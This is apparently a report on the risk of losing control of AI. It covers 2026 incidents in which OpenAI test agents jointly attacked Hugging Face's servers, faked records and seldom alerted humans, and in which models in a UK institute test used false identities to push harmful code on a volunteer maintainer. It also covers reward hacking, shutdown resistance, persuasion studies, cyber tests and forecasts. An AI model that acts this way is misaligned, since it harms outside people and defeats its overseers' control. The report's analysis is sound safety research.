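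Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the set-up to get the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website offered no way to do so. The agent took full control of the computer, changed the time and was rewarded too. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks they extended that habit to channels they weren't supposed to use.

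### What the agents did about the rules

METR found that agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and found none that concluded it was allowed, so misunderstanding can't explain the attack. One agent noted that the attack was out of bounds but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Ethical objections occasionally had an effect. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher from a hacked account to request access to some data, but dropped the idea after a third agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. But over 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for some hours joined the attack once it had started.

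Among about 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six in which an agent considered telling a human what was happening, and none in which an agent actually told anyone. The agents worked hard to deceive automatic systems. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked, apparently all as small tests. The agents rarely wrote about hiding from people, although some gave harmful files innocent-sounding descriptions.

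These findings come with unusual limitations. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study records often millions of words long. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so the behaviour may have been worse than its summaries suggested. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with the investigators and could remove confidential details. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

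### The British institute's test

Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident while comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking skills. It ran seven models on the networks 122 times in total. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations without permission during 10 of those runs.

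Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took seventeen of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. These rates are rough because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

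In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a publicly used software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI detected unusual network traffic on 28 July, stopped the runs within about an hour, and has found no evidence of real-world harm. It warns, however, that in several cases the agent failed only because a person was alert.

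Conditions in both incidents made misconduct more likely than it would be in ordinary use, though not in the same way.

| Condition | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous hacking | Off on purpose | Off on purpose |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Open on purpose |
| Faults in the task | Some tasks were impossible | Some prompts wrongly suggested that no permitted solution existed |
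| Instructions | Use only one named weakness | No explicit ban on misusing the internet or deceiving people |
| Detection | Six days after the attack ended | On the last day of the activity, by a general security alarm |

Faults in the tasks don't fully explain this behavior, since AISI found that some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its evidence so far is mixed. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation may treat a false identity as part of the exercise. That would make the deception less sinister, but it could still harm the person deceived.

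Anthropic has also reported incidents in which its agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is hard to believe about the Hugging Face attack, because the victim disclosed it four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. AISI also lacks that motive, since it doesn't sell models.

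### Repairs

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It has promised tighter limits on what agents can reach, more monitoring of their written reasoning, changes to training and a central team for incidents. AISI disabled internal access to its most capable models on the day of the discovery. It now plans to watch tests as they run and to require a reason for any internet access.

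OpenAI also reports that its commercial products have protections that the test lacked. In preliminary experiments, agents running with those products' software and standing instructions were more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems. If that result holds up, a customer's assistant is much less likely to behave like the agents in the test. The result is less reassuring about models inside the laboratories, where the newest models are and where developers switch protections off to find out what a model can do.

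By the definition used here, the Hugging Face attack was at most a brief and partial loss of control. Hugging Face could still lock the agents out, and OpenAI could switch them off once it knew about the attack. But for more than a week OpenAI didn't know what the agents were doing, so it couldn't correct them. The agents also kept finding new methods after a repair, which the Morris worm of 1988 could not do.

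### Overeager work or the pursuit of power

The more reassuring reading of these events is that the agents were overeager, doing almost anything that might help them finish an assigned task but pursuing no goal beyond it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, took this view, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). AISI likewise concluded that its agents acted to complete their task. The more alarming reading is that the agents were starting to pursue power (access, resources and freedom from oversight) beyond what any task required.

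Most of the details favour overeagerness as the explanation. Gemini stopped resisting shutdown once its work was done. Agents with solvable tasks seldom appeared on OpenAI's message board. The agent that had coordinated much of the cheating seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face when it found no link to the test, though its record ends soon afterwards. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents waited or told the others that their login details had expired. None of the agents in AISI's test tried to break out of its sandbox.

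OpenAI's agents were also willing to end their own runs. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their task, so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. One hesitated because it had a large budget left, then decided that the information would help many others. This is strong evidence against a drive for self-preservation in those agents. But it is only partly reassuring, because switching off one agent does little to stop a group whose members willingly end their own runs and pass on their notes.

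Other details fit the alarming reading better. Two-thirds of the agents METR classified sought login details or access to shared systems. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them, aiming only to find something useful and increase what the group could do. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents went back to OpenAI's shared service and gained administrator control of it. METR doesn't know what they used that control for, if anything.

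The two readings overlap, because people who worry about instrumental goals expect a system to seek power in order to finish its task. The July record supports that part of their argument. It shows agents gathering access because access is useful, with no sign of hatred, a plan to rule anyone, or power-seeking as a final goal. It gives little support to the much bigger claim that agents would go on to disempower humanity.

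### Lessons from research on apes

Researchers can also read too much into what agents write. An AI system is said to be "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the ape researchers believed that their animals were producing sentences, but others who studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim concluded that he was mostly copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too freely, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

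The critique came a year before the July incidents, and the evidence from them addresses only part of it. Agents did break into a company's servers, whatever anyone thinks their motives were, and the investigators counted behaviour across more than a thousand records instead of picking out a few striking ones. But the warning about human traits still applies. When an agent finds the message board and writes "OH MY GOD!", or calls its own sacrifice altruistic, it is using the words a person would use, which aren't enough to show why it acted. The complaint about theory also still applies, because almost any rule-breaking can be described afterwards as either eagerness or ambition.

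A better test would use situations where the two readings predict different behaviour. Researchers could give agents tasks they can solve honestly, leave login details that grant broad access within reach, and make it clear that using them won't improve the score. Overeager agents should ignore the login details and, once the task is over, give up any access they have gained. Agents that pursue power should take the access anyway, keep or hide it after finishing, and perhaps accept a worse score to gain more. If agents did this across many unrelated tasks, despite clear instructions not to, overeagerness would no longer be a plausible explanation.

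METR has called for investigations of this kind into the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them. The questions agreed for its work on Hugging Face were narrower, leaving out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also couldn't run new experiments on the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had already cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

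## How software could gain power over daily life without robots

A program produces text, numbers and commands, which change the physical world only when a person or a machine acts on them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July worked entirely through computers that people had built and connected. A system without robots could persuade or pay people to act for it, or break into the computers that run existing machines. People could also give it decisions to make, without any effort on its part.

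### Persuading people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether AI could change people's minds better than skilled human persuaders. They released the study in June and have since added a follow-up. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each of them to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that chatted about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards the participants rated the proposal again. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved opinion than the unrelated chat did.

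| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 |
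| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 |
| AI models from four companies | Instructions to persuade with information | About 12.9 |

The humans had financial reasons to try. The best performers in every group except the first could win up to £1,000, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI average.

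The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very poor at noticing which persuaders gave them false information.

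In the fourth experiment, which involved real money, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After talking with a canvasser or with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

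Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1, neither Claude's appeal nor the canvassers' detectably affected how much they gave.

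To change a country's opinions, a system would therefore have to keep talking to millions of people. It would also have to hold their attention without paying them, whereas the researchers paid their participants. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the human persuaders were strangers who used only text, so a friend or a face-to-face salesperson might do better than the AI.

Fading matters less if the system needs one person to do one thing, such as approving a payment or opening an account. The donation result is the closest evidence for that, but giving away a few pence of a bonus is much easier than breaking an employer's rules. In the British institute's July incident, a volunteer refused an agent's harmful code even though the agent had invented several people to press for it. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that a misaligned system could persuade the people assigned to check it,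 but nobody in their experiments was as wary as a trained auditor should be.

Persuasive AI could also give power to people instead of machines. A campaign with the best model could beat rivals who had better arguments, and the company that built the model could decide which positions the model would promote.

### Paying people

A program with access to a bank account could pay for physical work by people who don't know what it is for. Customers already hire strangers over the internet to deliver packages, assemble equipment or write software, often without meeting them. A person hired by the program might assume that the customer was human.

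The program would first need money, which it could steal or earn by doing online work. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them an advantage if they coordinated. This suggests the sums could become large, since an AI that can run as a very large number of copies doesn't have to be a genius to earn a great deal.

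People could also provide the money legally. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through corporations with their own assets, partly so that somebody can be held liable for the harm the agents do. The paper considers the objection that this would speed up people's loss of power, and replies that people would still vote for representatives and regulate AI. According to the paper, a corporation's human owner would also probably have little reason to let the AI spend the corporation's assets on its own goals. But the paper adds that if the business did well, the owner might rationally offer the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets as it liked.

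Payment is easier to trace than persuasion. Banks check who their customers are, large transfers attract attention, and a hired worker can quit or call the police. These checks work best against a program that has to hide, and would do little to stop one spending its owner's money with permission.

### Entering computer systems

Computers control much of the machinery people depend on, from warehouse conveyors to power stations. They also manage payrolls and bank accounts. An AI system that controlled those computers could affect people's lives without persuading or paying anyone.

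The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability on simulated networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives May 2026 results for two of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, this attack would take human experts about 20 hours, and an earlier version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

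Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so these results can't establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. They do show that both models could sometimes finish a long attack without help.

The simulations were also easier than most real targets. The networks were small and had no active defences, and AISI gave the models access at the start. A completion rate under those conditions doesn't predict success against a bank with a security team. It also doesn't measure whether an intruder could stay inside after the owners noticed, which matters more for lasting power. At Hugging Face, a real company, defenders managed to shut OpenAI's agents out.

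Some critics think Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. One of their arguments, mentioned in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), is that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of security tests. That is a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was exceptional, but it shouldn't reassure anyone defending a network, because it means at least two companies had models with these skills. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first, and AISI reports that some already do.

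### Gradual disempowerment

Software could gain power through delegation, without deceiving anyone or breaking into computer systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power over their own societies even if no AI system tried to take it.

Their argument begins with why institutions serve people now. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what companies sell. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and they need most citizens to obey the law without being forced. Even dictatorships need some cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think these needs helped to produce public education and wider political rights, because states wanted skilled workers and motivated armies.

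If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, those needs would weaken. Workers would lose their wages and therefore their influence as consumers. A strike would achieve little if the employer could run more copies of a program. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content.

Competition would make this hard to stop. A company that had people check every decision would be slower than its rivals and might go out of business. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend some of the money lobbying for laws that let them replace more, so people's loss of economic power would lead to a loss of political power. AI systems might also produce most of the news and entertainment that shape what voters want.

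Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks, so the change could look like prosperity. In the extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in a very rich economy. In this report's terms, gradual disempowerment would start as a takeover of daily life and end as a loss of control, and people might not be able to tell when one became the other.

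Kulveit and colleagues explain how the process could work, but they don't show that it is under way. They note that workers' share of US output has stayed near 60% for more than a century, which suggests that the process had hardly begun when they wrote. They expect AI to cause that share to fall because earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, while AI could eventually do nearly all mental work.

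### Who would hold the power instead

The main published objection is that somebody would still own the machines. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that people might stop earning wages, but points out that some would still own companies, land and shares. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If the systems do earn something, governments can tax it. The likely result is extreme inequality, with power held by a few owners and officials, rather than the disempowerment of everyone.

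Those few people would also have strong reasons to keep control, and if their AI systems were honest, those systems would give them good advice on how to do it. The essay's author therefore thinks the disempowerment of all humans depends on misalignment. He guesses that with well-aligned AI, this outcome is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned systems. He calls his notes very rough, so the factor of ten is a loose estimate.

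Ownership is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but property rights depend on a state that enforces them. People can also own something without directing it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. However, this example also supports the objection, because English kings didn't lose their power through quiet delegation alone. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him.

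The objection is also less reassuring than it sounds. If a thousand people owned the systems that did nearly all the work, almost everyone else would lose their say, even though humanity would still have control by a strict definition, because the owners could correct the systems or switch them off.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, also objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that accounts of gradual decline include the feedback that worsens the decline but leave out the feedback that slows it. In these accounts, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, though people have often organised against new technologies or changed how they used them. Public opinion gives his argument some support, since most Americans already say they are more concerned than excited about AI.

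Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and resist, but argued that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence the laws and opinions that might restrain them. Jedlička is probably right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but people could still lose a conflict. The strongest peaceful way for people to resist has been to threaten to stop working, and that threat becomes less effective as AI replaces them. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, while employers and governments still need the people who resist.

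### Using AI and giving up control

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to a news report cited in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Businesses also let software choose which products to recommend, which shares to trade and how to route goods, though Kulveit and colleagues say people still make most economic decisions.

These figures measure use, and people can use AI without giving up control. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe can ignore the answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about institutions, noting that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. People would be permanently disempowered only if they lost both their influence and any realistic way to get it back.

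Sharma and colleagues tried to measure something closer to a loss of control in individuals. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common problem, false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

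In some cases, users asked Claude to write complete romantic messages and say how many hours to wait before sending them, and they seemed to send the messages almost unchanged. A few later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so a company that trained its models to please people could make the problem worse.

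The low rate suggests that most use is harmless in this sense, but the study has limits. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic when they wrote it, and the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm because they couldn't see what users did afterwards. Even a rate well below one in a thousand can mean many conversations when hundreds of millions of people use such products. The tool analyzed each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect whether a company or a government had come to depend on AI.

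That kind of dependence can grow while the rules stay the same. Suppose a hospital uses a program to draw up its staff rota. At first a manager checks every rota, corrects mistakes and could go back to a spreadsheet at any time. Ten years later the manager still signs each rota, but everyone who knew how to make one has retired, and the hospital's other software accepts only the program's format. The manager still has the authority to reject a rota, but doing so might close a ward. Counting the hospitals that use such a program wouldn't show whether people had kept control. Someone would have to check how often managers overrule the program and whether the hospital could run without it for a week.

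People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars. Hardly anyone can do this now that satellite navigation exists, but most travellers can still go where they like.

### The people who keep the machines running

The strongest argument against a takeover by software is that software needs people to keep it going. Language models run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. People mine the raw materials, make the chips, build the power stations and repair the equipment. Robots can't yet do most of this work, so a system that got rid of people would soon stop running.

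Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss AI's dependence on people in a published debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. No one has counted them, and Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes.

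Lee thinks the number will fall slowly. A robot may do 99% of a job and still need a person on site for the rest, whether in a mine in Chile or in the crawl space under a particular house. Robots also have to be cheap to repair, because a machine that goes back to the factory every week can't replace a worker who lasts for decades. And much of what workers know isn't in any manual. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants.

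Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this kind of knowledge, since chip production can't keep up with demand. She also expects more capable systems to work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's middle estimate is 50 years. The slow progress of household robots supports Lee's view, at least for the next few years.

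This dependence makes it very unlikely that a system will deliberately replace humanity and carry on without it in the near term. A system that planned to keep running would have to keep tens of millions of people alive, fed and willing to work. But this reasoning applies only to systems that plan in this way. In July, some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own runs to help others, so an agent won't necessarily avoid an action that would end badly for it. A system could also do serious damage by mistake, or before it understood what it depended on.

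An AI system that needs human labour can still use persuasion, payment and break-ins, because all three work through people or through machines that people maintain. That need even gives it more reason to use them. Cotra worries that the number of people needed could fall to a few thousand, and then a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. Tens of millions of workers are much harder to recruit in secret, though many of them could keep the machines running just by doing their ordinary jobs.

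Gradual disempowerment depends only partly on robots. Electricians, miners and repair crews would keep their bargaining power until robots could do their work, and they could use it on behalf of everyone else. Accountants and office managers would lose theirs much sooner, and AI would take over many of their decisions. Lee thinks an AI model may be able to run a whole society a decade or more before robots can do everything, by giving instructions to people who wear cameras and earpieces. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. They could still refuse because the system would need their physical labor, but enough of them would have to refuse together.

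## How soon, and whether a distant or uncertain risk deserves work now

The slow progress of household robots is a poor guide to when software might become capable enough for people to lose control of it. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are more relevant. AGI roughly means a system that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. The forecast dates run from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because forecasters define AGI differently.

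### What the forecasters are predicting

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a strict definition of AGI. The system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as the human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026 the institute asked a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

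The median expert gave it an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances for each date by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the chance reaches 50% only some years after 2050.

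AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its latest results, published in September 2026, are from a survey conducted in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 researchers gave an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

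The survey's date for when machines could take over every occupation, however, was 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the two answers are 56 years apart, and the team that ran the survey doesn't know why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to wording among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

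Anthony (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked users of Metaculus, a website that combines their forecasts, when a single system would be able to pass several tests. The first, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, is a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose the machine. Another requires the system to assemble a model car when connected to suitable robot hardware. The middle forecast was June 2033 in October 2025 and September 2032 the following March, according to a copy of the page at Longterm Wiki. By July 2026 it was October 2032.

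The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. One of the steps the group forecasts on the way to general AI is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this step from late 2029 to mid-2028.

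A later step is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028.

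| Forecast | What has to happen | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, late 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, late 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a fixed set of tests | October 2032 |
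| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI alone is better at AI research than the best people without AI | 2027 |

Some researchers think AGI is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and 22% said such a system existed. Another 24% expected one within two years, but 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough.

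The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies a chance well below 20% that general AI will arrive in the near term, meaning by the end of 2031. Metaculus users imply a chance somewhat below half, and the AI Futures Project a chance well above half. General AI before 2032 is therefore a serious possibility, though most of these forecasters don't expect it. Its arrival would not in itself be a loss of control, which depends on what goals the systems have and how well people can correct them.

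### METR's time horizon

Many forecasts rely on a measure from METR, the organisation that studied the cheating models and the Hugging Face attack. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long the work takes a person, though the model may finish it in minutes.

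METR's time horizon estimates rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The horizon for reliable work is much shorter, at 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview when measured at an 80% success rate.

The measure no longer works well for the strongest models because METR has too few long tasks. It estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires tasks that the model often fails. If a model solves nearly everything, the data fit a horizon of 20 hours about as well as one of 100. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. Longer tasks are slow and expensive to make because someone has to spend days or weeks on each one to time it. Cheating adds to the problem, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

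Small differences in the assumed doubling time lead to large differences in the forecast. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the horizon at first doubled about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, a seven-month doubling time would bring the horizon to about six working weeks by mid-2028. A four-month doubling time would bring it to about ten months of work, and a three-month doubling time to about four years.

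Even a perfect measurement of AI's time horizon wouldn't settle when AI can replace programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any would be. People also disagree about whether the trend in horizons should speed up. For these reasons, the AI Futures Project now prefers to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

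### AI that speeds up AI research

The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an eleven-week investigation with access to the company's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* sets out the main figures. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the reason. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers still directed the work.

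Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as without AI. Such reports are poor evidence. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The benchmark scores don't depend on impressions, but they come from Anthropic's own version of the index. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

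This report was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's new dates. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even their most aggressive model put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. Their simpler extrapolations now put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors. The forecast could easily move back, since it moved this far because of one partly redacted report about one company.

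Chan and colleagues examine whether such a speed-up could keep accelerating and compress years of progress into months, which they call an intelligence explosion. Better AI systems do more research, which produces still better systems, but new ideas also get harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality also doubles the research effort. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below.

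Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Based on the average figures, the first doubling takes about 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

That result is fragile. For two of the three areas, the 90% range for *r* extends below 1, where there would be no explosion. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Their case shows that a sudden acceleration is possible, but it can't be used to reliably predict when one would happen.

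### How earlier forecasts have fared

People have often predicted that AI would advance faster than it did. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would do better within five years, and hospitals are still training them. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That did not happen by any of the definitions in the table.

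*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, at least at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the forecast's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they thought 75% was closer.

Other forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that the best model would have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These mathematical problems, which include the Navier–Stokes problem, each carry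 a million-dollar prize. If OpenAI's result of September 2026 qualifies, it came fourteen years before that deadline.

Some group forecasts have done reasonably well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention. Expert surveys have also changed less than headlines suggest. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports that in 2012 and 2013, respondents' median date for machines that could do most human professions was between 2040 and 2050.

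Individual forecasters change their minds in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows Kokotajlo and Lifland moving their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. This record mostly supports wide margins of error, not the belief that general AI is always twenty years away or that experts always underestimate it. People who have to plan should allow for both early and late arrival.

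### The case for starting early

The argument for working on loss of control now does not need an early date. It combines three claims.

Losing control of AI could do irreversible harm. People usually learn to manage a technology by fixing the causes of accidents, as they did with aircraft, but in the worst cases of loss of control, the AI system would prevent them from doing so. Delaying AI can also do permanent harm, because patients may die waiting for medicines it would have helped to find. But people could resume the research after a delay, and they would have no such option after a permanent loss of control.

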